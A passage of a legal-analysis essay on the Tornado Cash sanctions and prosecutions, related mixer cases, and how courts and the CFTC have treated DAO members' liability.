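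Willett also concluded that the pools were not services, because a service involves human effort and the pools were tools that someone might use in performing one. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, since most people would say that an automatic car wash sells a service even if nobody is working there. The better reason is again that the pools had no owner, whereas a car wash has an owner who offers the service and takes the money.

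Tornado Cash's users won because nobody could own the tool, which is much rarer than a tool being general-purpose or having lawful uses. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) interprets the ruling as separating people who offer a service from people who create a tool, which goes further than the court did. A hammer is a tool, but it is also property, and the Treasury could block a shipment of hammers belonging to a sanctioned company.

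### What the court left open

The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organization the Treasury could sanction, or whether it had an interest in the pools. It also did not rule on smart contracts that people can still change. Willett remarked that some of these can be owned, in the sense that developers can disconnect and replace them, and that the operator of a changeable mixer could make a real contract with a customer. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* reasonably infers that contracts a DAO still controls might be property.

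A developer can therefore put a program beyond this statute by permanently giving up control of it. Grokster's designers gave up control for similar reasons after *Napster*, but under *Van Loon*, having little control isn't enough if someone could still switch the program off. A developer who gives up the ability to block a thief also loses the ability to repair a bug that lets a thief empty the pool. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) treats the choice between changeable and immutable code as both a legal and a technical decision.

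### The delisting and the end of the lawsuits

On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list. This went further than the appeals court had required, because it freed the website and the changeable contracts as well as the pools. The Treasury did not concede that it had to act. It said it had "exercised our discretion" after reviewing the novel legal and policy issues, according to Security Affairs. The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told Pitman in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot, meaning nothing was left to decide. The users objected that the Treasury could list Tornado Cash again. Greenbacker and colleagues, lawyers at Paul Hastings, thought the Treasury was trying to preserve its freedom to act and avoid a broader ruling.

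Pitman sided with the users and declared the listing unlawful in a final judgment, which MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reported on 28 April. As quoted in Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*, the judgment sets the listing aside and the government is "permanently enjoined from enforcing it". DL News' *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions* took this to mean that the Treasury can never sanction Tornado Cash again, but the quoted words bar only enforcement of the old listing. A new listing that named only the changeable contracts would raise the questions the Fifth Circuit declined to answer.

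A second appeal might have settled some of these questions. Coin Center (2025), a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users and developers, argued in a separate suit that immutable contracts are neither sanctioned persons nor their property. A Florida judge ruled for the Treasury in 2023, and Coin Center appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. After the delisting, the two sides jointly asked that court to end the case, according to The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to an end* (2025). On 3 July 2025 the court vacated the Florida ruling and ordered the case dismissed, CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* reports. That leaves *Van Loon* as the only appeals court decision on the Tornado Cash sanctions. It binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but judges elsewhere may disagree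 with it.

### People, and the gap in the statute

*Van Loon* limits how one statute applies to code. It does not protect the people who wrote the code, and the prosecutions of Tornado Cash's developers went ahead. The Treasury can still sanction people. According to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting* (2025), it listed Semenov in August 2023 for promoting the mixer and strengthening its anonymity after he learned that the Lazarus Group was using it. OFAC (2025) kept him on the list when it removed the mixer, though it dropped one of its two grounds for listing him. The Lazarus Group has been on the list since 2019, so its stolen money remains off limits to Americans whatever software has moved it.

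Critics of the ruling can fairly object that it leaves a gap where the government has the fewest alternatives. If a mixer has an operator, police can arrest the operator or seize the servers. An immutable mixer keeps running whatever happens to its developers, and the hackers who use it help fund North Korea's nuclear and missile programs. In 2021, more than 65% of the cryptocurrency North Korea stole went through mixers, up from 21% in 2019.

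Willett accepted that the gap was real. The statute dates from 1977, before the modern internet, and he wrote that "mending a statute's blind spots" was a job for Congress. His answer about who should fix the problem is sound, but he was less persuasive in suggesting that the sanctions achieved little because the pools kept working. Axios' *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list* (2025) confirms that people kept using them. But a mixer hides each user among the others, so sanctions that deter law-abiding Americans make the remaining users, including hackers, easier to trace, even though the hackers can still use it.

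Congress could pass a new law forbidding Americans to send money to listed programs, whether or not anyone owns them. Lawyers at Bracewell (2024) expected attempts to extend the statute to immutable contracts. Such a law would have to excuse people who receive money they never asked for, and it would take a useful form of privacy away from people like Almeida. It would also be easy to get around for a while. Jerry Brito of Coin Center told Fortune in 2022 that someone would "no doubt" adjust Tornado Cash's public code and release it under another name, and the Treasury would then have to find and list the copy.

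## When do developers answer for crimes committed through a protocol they built?

The criminal cases against the people who built Tornado Cash continued after the Fifth Circuit's ruling on sanctions. Roman Storm, one of the mixer's three founders, went on trial in New York in July 2025, and on 6 August a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on two other, more serious charges. A year later, the judge had not decided whether the conviction should stand.

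### The case against Roman Storm

Federal prosecutors charged Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. According to the IRS's *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations* (2023), the first two charges each carry up to 20 years in prison and the third up to five. Because these were conspiracy charges, prosecutors had to prove that Storm agreed with others to commit the crimes, but not that he had laundered money himself. Semenov was still at large when the charges became public.

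Nobody could change the mixer's pools after 2020, so prosecutors built their case on the fact that the founders kept paying for hosting, promoting the mixer and improving it. In a later letter to the court, prosecutors counted more than 250 changes to the mixer's infrastructure during the period the charges cover, as The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026) reports. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who testified for the defense, confirmed that the pools were immutable but told a prosecutor that the website, the user interface and the relayer registry could all be changed, according to Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site.

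The founders also knew about particular thefts, as victims of hacks wrote to them asking for help. In spring 2022 the Lazarus Group used the mixer to launder hundreds of millions of dollars from the Ronin hack, the theft from the Axie Infinity project that also led the Treasury to sanction Blender. The FBI publicly named the Lazarus Group as the thief, and the founders announced that they were blocking sanctioned addresses. The block worked on the mixer's website but not on its command-line program, which did the same job. An investigator told the jury that this was like closing one of a building's two doors, according to Blockworks' *Hacker, IRS agent take Storm trial stand as government winds down case*.

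That comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody could block a third route, in which anyone with the skill sent money straight to the pools. The episode is damaging because the indictment alleges that the founders agreed in private chats that the block would be ineffective, while publicly presenting it as compliance.

Prosecutors used other messages to show what Storm wanted. He had called reports of hackers using the mixer "advertising", and the founders had posed in Tornado Cash T-shirts with a washing machine on them. According to The Rage, a publication about financial surveillance, he also advised that a marketing message present the mixer as "not entirely about helping bad guys". In August 2022, the month of the Treasury's sanctions, he sold about $8 million of the project's TORN tokens through an account in someone else's name, using a Russian proxy.

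The defense called the shirts a joke and pointed to messages in which the founders panicked about the Ronin money. Defense lawyer David Patton asked why the founders were not discussing how to attract more hackers if they wanted them as customers. Patton also disputed the motive. The Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* puts the founders' profits at more than $12 million, but Storm's money came from selling tokens, which Patton said lost value when news of criminal use came out. The point about tokens is a fairly good answer to the claim that Storm had a stake in the crimes, but a weaker answer to the claim that he knew about them.

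The two sides also described the mixer's customers very differently. The prosecutor Benjamin Gianforti said in his closing argument that at least $1 billion in dirty cryptocurrency had passed through the mixer in two years, and that for brief periods more than half of all deposits came from hacks or scams. The defense later said the criminal share over the whole period was at most 15%. Both percentages can be true, because a single large theft could exceed a few weeks of ordinary deposits. Gianforti compared Tornado Cash to a laundromat that really cleans clothes but exists mainly to launder money, and called decentralization "the big lie", according to DL News' *Roman Storm prosecutors attack privacy 'distraction' in closing arguments*. Patton compared Tornado Cash to a phone, which is also very useful to criminals.

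In *The Tornado Cash case*, White describes misattributed chat messages and questionable victim testimony in the prosecution's case, and blames the government's changing cryptocurrency policy for leaving prosecutors scrambling.

After about four weeks of trial, the jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge and deadlocked on the money laundering and sanctions charges. Blockworks' *Roman Storm seeks acquittal in Tornado Cash trial* wrongly reports that the jurors acquitted him of violating sanctions. The difference matters because prosecutors can retry a charge after a deadlock but not after an acquittal.

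### An unlicensed business that needed no licence

The licensing offence, section 1960 of the federal criminal code, offers prosecutors three ways to show that a money-transmitting business was "unlicensed":

- It lacked a licence that a state required.
- It failed to register with FinCEN, the part of the Treasury that enforces anti-money-laundering rules.
- It moved money that the defendant knew came from a crime, or that someone intended to use for one.

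Prosecutors originally charged Storm under the second and third. In April 2025, Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, sent federal prosecutors a memo telling them to stop pursuing mixers for their users' acts or for unwitting violations of regulations. On 15 May, Storm's prosecutors dropped the claim that Tornado Cash should have registered (Raymond and Akbari, 2025, *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness*). The government was therefore no longer claiming that Storm needed a licence when the jury convicted him of a licensing offence.

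Peter Van Valkenburgh, who runs the advocacy group Coin Center, asked how anyone could be unlicensed if no agency licensed the activity. Storm's lawyers argued that the third version must therefore apply only to businesses that have registered. Prosecutors replied that this would be absurd, because a business could then move unlimited criminal money as long as it did not register. The prosecutors' reading is better, since the statute lists the three versions as alternatives. The word "unlicensed" is a misleading name for the third. But before the trial, the presiding judge, Katherine Polk Failla, spoke of "the craziness of what the charge looks like" and warned prosecutors that they were walking a fine line, according to L33tz in *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says*.

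It is harder to determine whether Tornado Cash transmitted money at all. In guidance from May 2019, FinCEN classified someone who provides an anonymizing service as a money transmitter, because they accept customers' money and send it on. It classified someone who provides anonymizing software as a seller of tools, because customers use the software to move their own money. For cryptocurrency wallets, FinCEN looked at whether the company had "total independent control" over the customer's funds. A bank has that control, but the maker of a wallet program does not if only the users hold the keys.

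This is the closest thing in American financial regulation to an official neutral-tool rule. Storm relied on it because Tornado Cash users kept the secret keys to their deposits, and nobody else could withdraw them. Failla rejected the argument in 2024, before the trial, and later said that "a control requirement is not in the statute". Section 1960 has its own definition of money transmitting, which covers transferring funds on behalf of the public "by any and all means".

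Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* criticizes the judge for ignoring FinCEN's rules. It argues that the banking statute doesn't oblige anyone to register until the Treasury issues regulations, so a court has to look at the regulations to know who broke the law. That seems right for the charge of failing to register. But Coin Center, which had backed Storm's motion, conceded that the charge of knowingly moving criminal money did not depend on those regulations and "may still stand". It predicted that this charge would be harder to prove because prosecutors would have to establish what Storm knew, but the jury convicted him on it.

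After dropping the registration claim, prosecutors no longer relied on FinCEN's rules, so Failla barred Storm from mentioning FinCEN to the jury. Jurors therefore did not hear that the regulator had told developers something close to what Storm believed.

Even without a control requirement, someone has to transfer the funds. Prosecutors said that when a user deposited through the website, the site sent instructions to the user's wallet, which made the transaction. For withdrawals, they said a relayer usually sent the transaction to the blockchain for a fee, and they treated the relayers as part of the group running Tornado Cash. The argument is much stronger for withdrawals, because a relayer acts for a customer each time. But Storm's lawyers say that he never earned fees from the relayer network and that users could withdraw without a relayer.

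In an earlier brief, prosecutors had argued more broadly that a thing can transfer something without controlling it, as a frying pan transfers heat. But the pan's manufacturer doesn't transfer heat each time someone fries an egg. To show that Storm was himself transferring funds, and had not just built a tool that others used to do so, prosecutors had to rely on the website, the relayers and the hosting bills.

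### The argument over *Cox*

On 2 April 2026, eight days after the Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider in *Cox*, Storm's lawyers sent the decision to Failla. They argued that knowing about misuse is not the same as intending it. AMBCrypto's *DOJ rejects Roman Storm defense* calls this the "neutral tool" argument. By this reasoning, if Cox could keep serving subscribers after thousands of notices about their piracy without intending to help them pirate, a developer who knew that thieves used his mixer did not necessarily intend to help the thieves.

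In a 7 April letter quoted by Inner City Press (2026), prosecutors answered that Storm's conduct "bears no resemblance" to Cox's. They said he lied to victims by claiming to have little control over the protocol, and that the founders discussed feasible measures against crime but decided not to adopt them. They called his response to criminal use "window dressing at best and outright misdirection at worst" and contrasted it with Cox's "robust and 98% effective" anti-piracy system.

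This is generous to Cox, which had cut off 32 subscribers after more than 163,000 notices. It also relies on a part of the opinion that mattered little, because the Supreme Court's rule does not require a provider to discourage misuse.

A better answer for the government is that *Cox* interpreted a copyright statute with no text on secondary liability, whereas Congress wrote section 1960 to punish people who knowingly move criminal money. If Tornado Cash was a money-transmitting business and Storm helped run it, his knowledge of where the money came from is part of the offence, so *Cox* does little to help him on that charge.

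It is more useful on the two undecided charges. To convict Storm of conspiring to launder money, a jury has to find that he agreed with others to do it, and someone can know that criminals use a service without agreeing to anything with them. *Falcone*, the 1940 case about suppliers selling sugar to illegal distillers, is arguably a better precedent for Storm than *Cox*, because it was a criminal conspiracy case and drew the same distinction between knowledge and agreement. Prosecutors can respond with *Direct Sales*, in which the jury could infer an agreement from years of huge morphine orders.

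### When did running the mixer become a crime?

Failla heard arguments on Storm's motion for acquittal on 9 April 2026. A judge can grant such a motion after a conviction if no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. According to L33tz's *Acquittal For Storm?*, Storm's lawyer Brian Klein called the website "a neutral tool", and Failla replied that this was something she had "not seen in case law". Judges have used the phrase for years in Section 230 cases, but that statute does not limit federal criminal law.

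Klein said that the government was really accusing Storm of failing to stop other people, and that this was at most negligence. Failla disagreed, saying prosecutors had been clear that they were relying on things Storm did. But she struggled to get them to say which of those things were crimes, or when they became crimes.

The prosecutor Ben Arad agreed that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime, but said that every step Storm took to further the service "was a criminal act". He reasoned that a mixer hides stolen money better when it also holds a lot of honest money, so a change that attracted honest users helped the thieves as well. The technical premise is correct, but as a rule of criminal law his argument would make any useful improvement a crime once some of the users were criminals. Failla compared such changes to Microsoft changing the look of Windows, which criminals may like too.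 She told Arad that he had been doing better before he started talking, as DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* also reports.

Arad had a better point about the defense that Storm lacked control. Failla asked whether Storm had committed a crime by failing to shut the mixer down, and Arad answered that Storm could have withdrawn from the operation. A developer who cannot shut down a mixer can still stop paying for its website. On this view, prosecutors are holding Storm responsible for his own continued help, so it does not matter that the pools would have kept working after he left.

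It is hard to know when he had to leave. Klein's answer was "Nobody knows". Spring 2022 is the most plausible date, since by then the founders knew that a particular thief was moving a particular haul and kept running the service. An argument limited to those months would cover less conduct than Arad's did, but it would not make ordinary software updates criminal.

Failla warned both sides against reading too much into her questions. On 24 April she set a retrial on the money-laundering and sanctions charges for 26 October 2026, subject to her ruling on the acquittal motion. In August, with the motion still undecided, she moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). She could uphold the conviction, throw it out, or end the case by acquitting Storm on all three charges. She has said that the "stability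 of the verdict is very much in play", as quoted in DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026).

### Protection by policy and by statute

Two weeks after the verdict, the Justice Department announced a policy that might have prevented the charge. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said it would not approve new money-transmitting charges against a third party without custody and control of users' assets if the software is truly decentralized and "solely automates peer to peer transactions". He added that other charges might be appropriate if there was criminal intent, according to DL News' *Prosecutors continue to pursue Roman Storm despite DOJ guidance*.

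This comes close to adopting the custody test that Failla refused to read into the statute. But it covers only new charges, and prosecutors went on defending Storm's conviction. They also say that Tornado Cash was never truly decentralized, so it might not have met the test anyway. Because the usual time limit for federal charges is five years, a future Justice Department with a different policy could prosecute a developer for conduct that the present one chose not to charge.

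Only Congress can give developers lasting protection. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* lists two attempts to do so. In July 2025 the House passed the CLARITY Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets, by 294 votes to 134. Under the bill, developers who do not control users' funds would not be money transmitters. In February 2026 members of both parties introduced a narrower bill that would confine section 1960 to people who control their customers' money.

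Supporters see these bills as a defense of software in general. Blockchain Association's *Letter in Support of Roman Storm and Software Developers* objects to efforts to "criminalize neutral infrastructure". A custody test has the advantage that developers can apply it before they release anything, unlike a test based on how many thieves later use the protocol. Its drawback is that it misses other ways of helping a criminal, such as running the website, matching the users and taking a fee without ever holding a key.

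### Samourai Wallet and Bitcoin Fog

The founders of Samourai Wallet built a program that let people hold their own bitcoin. Their company also ran a server that grouped users so that they could combine their payments into one transaction, which made it hard to tell whose coins were whose. Each user signed with their own key, so Samourai never had custody of the coins. But it collected fees, and the mixing would have stopped without its server.

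In August 2023, senior FinCEN staff told the prosecutors that Samourai's lack of custody "would strongly suggest that Samourai is not acting as an MSB" (a money services business, which has to register). The prosecutors charged the founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, anyway, and the defense learned about the conversation only after the indictment. At the end of July 2025, as Storm's trial reached closing arguments, both men pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The government dropped the money-laundering charge as part of the deal, although The Block describes the plea as one to money laundering. Rodriguez received five years in prison and Hill four.

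Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty, so no judge had to rule on the custody question, and it remains open. The evidence of intent also seems more damaging than in Storm's case. According to prosecutors, Rodriguez described mixing in a private message as "money laundering for bitcoin", and Hill recommended Samourai on a darknet forum to someone looking for a way to clean dirty money. These messages are evidence of intent in much the same way as the advertisements that StreamCast prepared for former Napster users.

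Bitcoin Fog was a simpler case. Customers sent it bitcoin, and it later paid out different coins, minus a fee. Its operator held the money, chose when to send it and could have refused any customer. In March 2024 a jury in Washington convicted Roman Sterlingov of money laundering and running an unlicensed business, and a judge later sentenced him to twelve and a half years. Sterlingov's main defense was that he was not the operator. He had little basis for a neutral-tool argument, because under FinCEN's guidance this kind of mixer is plainly a service.

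Most mixers in use today look more like Samourai than Bitcoin Fog. *North Korea's Favorite Bitcoin Mixer Criticized for Not Blocking Stolen Funds* (Torpey, 2026) describes a coordinator known as Kruw, who runs a service that groups bitcoin users without holding their money. In November 2026, Kruw was celebrating the service's growth online when an investigator, ZachXBT, pointed out that North Korea was its biggest user. The stolen money allegedly included proceeds of a $387.5 million theft from the exchange Bitget that September. A pure custody test would protect the service because it never holds users' money. But a central coordinator could refuse particular coins, and after ZachXBT's public warning it would be hard to claim ignorance. Galeotti's policy would protect Kruw only if prosecutors accepted that a mixer with one coordinator is truly decentralized.

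### Alexey Pertsev in the Netherlands

Dutch judges were much less receptive to the neutral-tool argument. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted Alexey Pertsev, the third developer of Tornado Cash, of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court reasoned that Tornado Cash itself laundered the money by concealing its origin, and held the developers responsible. It rejected the idea that criminals had merely abused a legitimate tool, because the developers had combined very strong anonymity with almost no means of checking users.

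Pertsev argued that he could not intervene because the pools were immutable. The Dutch court replied that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do it. The court treated giving up control as part of his wrongdoing, whereas in *Van Loon* doing so took the pools outside the sanctions statute.

The difference comes partly from Dutch law, which treats someone as intending a result if they knowingly accept a considerable chance of it. That is easier to prove than the agreement that American prosecutors needed for a conspiracy. The ruling is still very broad, because a developer who builds a strong privacy tool for honest reasons, knowing that some thieves will use it, seems to have accepted that chance as soon as they release it. Pertsev was still appealing in April 2026, so a higher court may narrow the ruling.

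### Risley and the authors of Uniswap

Failla had been far more sympathetic to developers in a civil case. Uniswap is a protocol for trading cryptocurrency on Ethereum. Anyone can create a token and open a market for it there, and some of these tokens are scams. Nessa Risley and other investors lost money on scam tokens. They could not identify the issuers, so they sued Uniswap Labs, which had developed the protocol, along with its founder and some of its financial backers.

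Failla dismissed the suit in August 2023, a week after prosecutors announced the charges against Storm. She wrote that it "defies logic" to hold someone who drafts a platform's code liable under the securities law the investors had invoked because a third party misused the platform. She compared it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because a passenger used the car to rob a bank. In February 2025 the Second Circuit upheld her decision on the federal claims and sent the state-law claims back to her. The investors tried again with claims that included aiding and abetting fraud. Failla permanently dismissed these in March 2026 because the investors had not shown that Uniswap knew of the particular frauds and substantially assisted them, rather than merely providing a place where fraud could happen.

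Risley's suit and Storm's prosecution can be reconciled because they differed in the evidence of what the developers knew and in what had to be proved. Uniswap Labs ran a website and kept developing its protocol, much as Storm did, so control hardly distinguishes the cases. But the investors could show only that Uniswap knew in general that there were scams on its platform, while prosecutors had evidence that Storm knew about the Ronin money as it was passing through. The investors also had to prove that Uniswap helped the swindlers deceive them, which Section 1960 does not require prosecutors to prove of a defendant.

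Uniswap's developers are less safe than their victory in *Risley* suggests. Thieves use exchanges like Uniswap to swap stolen tokens. Like the Tornado Cash pools, Uniswap's contracts move those tokens at the user's command without anyone taking custody. If a hacker's address became public and Uniswap Labs kept serving it through the website, prosecutors could try the argument they made against Storm. *Risley* would be little help against it, because nobody in that case had asked whether Uniswap was transmitting money.

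## Does running a protocol through a decentralized organization remove the defendant?

The investors who sued Uniswap and lost had a company to sue. Some founders have tried to leave no such company by handing their protocol to the token holders of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). The holders may be anonymous and live anywhere, and none of them is in charge, so a regulator or an injured user may not know whom to sue.

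Founders can have better reasons for doing this, since people may be more willing to deposit money in a protocol that no company can close or quietly change. But the arrangement also removes the businesses that financial regulation depends on. *Regulating DeFi Platforms* (Fletcher, Martinez and Schwarcz, 2026) describes banks, brokers and exchanges as "compliance gatekeepers", which check customers and keep the records that regulators use. Smart contracts can do the trading without them, which leaves nobody obviously responsible for the checks.

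### Partnership by default

Under an old rule of business law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners unless they have set up a corporation, a limited liability company (LLC) or some other recognized entity. They don't have to sign anything, and California's statute applies "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Partners are jointly and severally liable for the business's debts, while the owners of an LLC normally risk only what they put in. Founders who replace an LLC with an unregistered decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) therefore give up that protection.

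The law also recognizes unincorporated associations, which are groups that people form by consent for a common purpose, without a charter. A darts league can be one. Plaintiffs can sue such a group under its own name. Members of a for-profit association are liable in much the same way as partners, while members of a nonprofit one are generally liable only for acts they authorized or took part in.

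### The bZx protocol

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner owned bZeroX, an LLC that ran a trading protocol called bZx. A trader who expected ether to rise against DAI, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, could put up ether as collateral. The protocol's smart contracts then borrowed DAI from a pool that other users had funded, exchanged it for more ether, and locked up that ether. The trader received a token that could gain or lose five times the change in price.

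American law requires most leveraged trading of this kind by ordinary customers to take place on a registered exchange, and requires firms that take the orders to verify their customers' identities. bZeroX had not registered, and its website advertised that there was "no need for any verification". Bean and Kistner also held administrator keys that let them change the code, pause trading and move the funds. They used the keys several times to pause trading after thefts.

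In August 2021 they transferred the keys to a DAO. Kistner told users on a public call that this would make bZx "future-proof". When regulators asked the project to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community", as the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* quotes him. (The CFTC is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and similar trading.)

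Kistner was wrong about this, because the token holders could do everything bZeroX had done. They could vote to pause trading or add identity checks. The day after the transfer, he and Bean proposed a budget for the DAO, and the holders approved it. Bean and Kistner had only passed their control to a larger group that included them, whereas Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up control of the mixer's pools. In December 2021 the holders renamed the group Ooki DAO.

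The CFTC announced a settlement with bZeroX and its two founders, Bean and Kistner, in September 2022. They agreed to pay $250,000 and to stop taking part in the DAO's governance, without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The CFTC held the founders liable for the period before the transfer because they controlled the company, and for the period afterwards as members of a for-profit unincorporated association, because they had voted their tokens. The second theory could apply to anyone else who had voted.

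### Suing through a chat box

On the same day, the CFTC sued Ooki DAO itself (CFTC, 2022). A plaintiff has to deliver the court papers to the defendant, but Ooki DAO had no address and no officers, so the CFTC sent them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick approved this method on 3 October, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update*.

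Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, asked Judge Orrick to reconsider. They argued that a DAO is a technology, and that suing one is like suing the internet. Orrick rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (December 2022). He wrote that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys, so the agency could sue the group that now held them. He added that the protocol was allegedly breaking federal law and that "someone must be responsible".

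Serving the DAO through its chat box was a smaller departure from existing practice than it sounds, because courts had allowed service by email for twenty years and sometimes by Facebook. The DAO had also plainly received the papers. Its members discussed the suit in the forum, its Twitter account commented on it, and it held an informal vote on how to respond. To be safe, Orrick had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner too, because they still held tokens.

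Orrick also suggested that people who held tokens without voting belonged to the association, because the point of holding a token was to be able to vote. He noted that nobody had offered him another reason for holding one. But people also buy tokens hoping the price will rise, and someone who bought a few on an exchange and forgot about them has not really joined a group to govern a trading platform.

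### A judgment against an absent defendant

Ooki DAO never appeared in court. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggests a practical reason, since anyone who came forward to defend the DAO would have tied themselves to it. On 8 June 2023, Judge Orrick entered a default judgment, which a court can do when the defendant does not respond. He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, the statutory maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations: running unregistered trading, acting as an unregistered broker, and failing to check customers' identities. The court's *Judgment* (2023) also bans the DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC, and orders it to take down its website. American web hosts and domain registrars must also remove the site once they are notified of the order.

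The decision is a weaker precedent than the CFTC's enforcement director suggested in calling it "precedent-setting" and a "wake-up call" for anyone hoping to avoid the law through a DAO (CFTC, 2023). A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges even after a full trial, and here there was no trial. The court's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) assumes that the CFTC's allegations are true, and Judge Orrick declined to adopt the agency's proposed findings of fact. He mistakenly treated the founders' settlement as an admission that the platform was illegal, although they had admitted nothing.

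The ruling's conclusion that a DAO can be an association, and therefore a "person" under the commodities statute, is the part most likely to persuade other judges. Orrick heard both sides of this question because the four outside groups had argued against that reading at length.

### Mersinger's dissent

Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, supported the charges against bZeroX and agreed that a DAO has to obey the law, but she objected to holding people liable because they had voted. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, pointed out that the commodities statute lists three ways to hold one person liable for another's violation: as a principal whose agent broke the law, as someone who controlled the violator, or as someone who aided and abetted the violation. The statute does not list membership in an organization.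 The commission had taken its theory from private disputes under state law, including a personal injury case.

She also gave the example of two people who hold tokens in a DAO when it votes on something unrelated to the commodities laws. If only one of them votes, the commission's definition makes that person, but not the other, personally liable for the DAO's violations. Even someone who voted for identity checks would become liable by voting, so the rule discourages voting by the people most likely to make a DAO comply.

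Mersinger would have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting instead. They had set up the DAO to run a protocol they knew well, and they kept promoting it afterwards. This seems the better route for government penalties because it depends on what a person did and knew. But it would not reach a large investor who passively collected a share of the profits. Her objection to borrowing state law also has little force when a private plaintiff sues over lost money, the sort of dispute partnership law was made for.

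### *Sarcuni* and the hacked users

The bZx DAO soon faced a private suit of this kind. In November 2021, a hacker emailed one of its developers an infected Word document and stole a private key. The key gave access to users' funds on two of the three blockchains the protocol ran on, and the hacker took about $55 million. Nineteen users who had lost $1.7 million between them sued for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. They alleged that the protocol had promised they would never have to worry about theft. The DAO had approved a compensation plan, but according to the complaint, full repayment would take thousands of years.

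In March 2023, Judge Larry Burns of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let most of the case go ahead. His *Order Denying in Part and Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2023) held that the users had plausibly alleged a general partnership among the token holders, who could vote on how to run the business and pay themselves from its treasury. The defendants called this a "radical expansion" of partnership law. Burns answered that they could have registered the DAO as an LLC but chose not to, and he quoted Kistner's "future-proof" speech.

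The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he did not find that anyone was a partner or had been careless. He kept Kistner and two investment companies, Hashed and AGE, in the case, although the companies said they had never held the tokens. He dismissed the claims against bZeroX and a sister company because the complaint did not allege that either had held any.

On Burns's reasoning, anyone who held a token was a partner, however few they had. This could include the protocol's own customers, because bZx gave voting tokens to people who lent to its pool. A lender who lost money in the hack might have been jointly liable to the other victims. The defendants argued that some of the plaintiffs must have held tokens too, but Burns thought the complaint was unclear on the point.

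### *Lido* and the large investors

Lido lets people earn rewards by using their ether to help secure the Ethereum network. Andrew Samuels bought its LDO tokens on an exchange, lost money, and sued Lido DAO and four investment firms, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities. Two of the firms, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, had told Judge Orrick two years earlier that a DAO was not an association.

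In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria held that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido DAO was a general partnership and that Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly were partners. He dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures. According to the passage quoted in Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), the complaint did not allege that Robot Ventures had "participated in Lido DAO governance". This was another ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the other three firms could still dispute the facts.

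Chhabria's approach makes more sense than Burns's. Someone who helps run a business for profit looks like a partner, and someone who only owns a tradable token looks more like a shareholder. But it has the drawback Mersinger identified, because investors can reduce their risk by staying out of governance.

### Legal wrappers and enforcement policy

Several states now offer DAOs a legal form, often called a wrapper, that limits their members' liability. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* lists Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming as states that had passed such laws by 2023. Wyoming's first version was a type of LLC. In 2024 the state added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, for groups of at least 100 members. A DUNA can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its members are not liable for its debts merely because they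 belong to it. It can run a business and pay people for their work, but it must spend its profits on its nonprofit purpose rather than pay dividends. Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt this form in 2025.

A wrapper protects the members by giving everyone else an entity to sue, which is the opposite of what Kistner wanted. It does not excuse a member's own wrongdoing, so a founder who knowingly helped a DUNA run an illegal exchange could still be liable for aiding and abetting. It also does not settle whether the protocol needed a licence.

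The CFTC kept bringing cases over decentralized trading for two years after it sued Ooki, but these were against companies it could find. It took action against Opyn, Deridex and ZeroEx in 2023 and against Uniswap Labs in 2024. Commissioner Mersinger dissented each time. Mersinger (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement with Uniswap Labs*, complained that the agency was still applying rules written for centralized businesses without explaining how a protocol could follow them.

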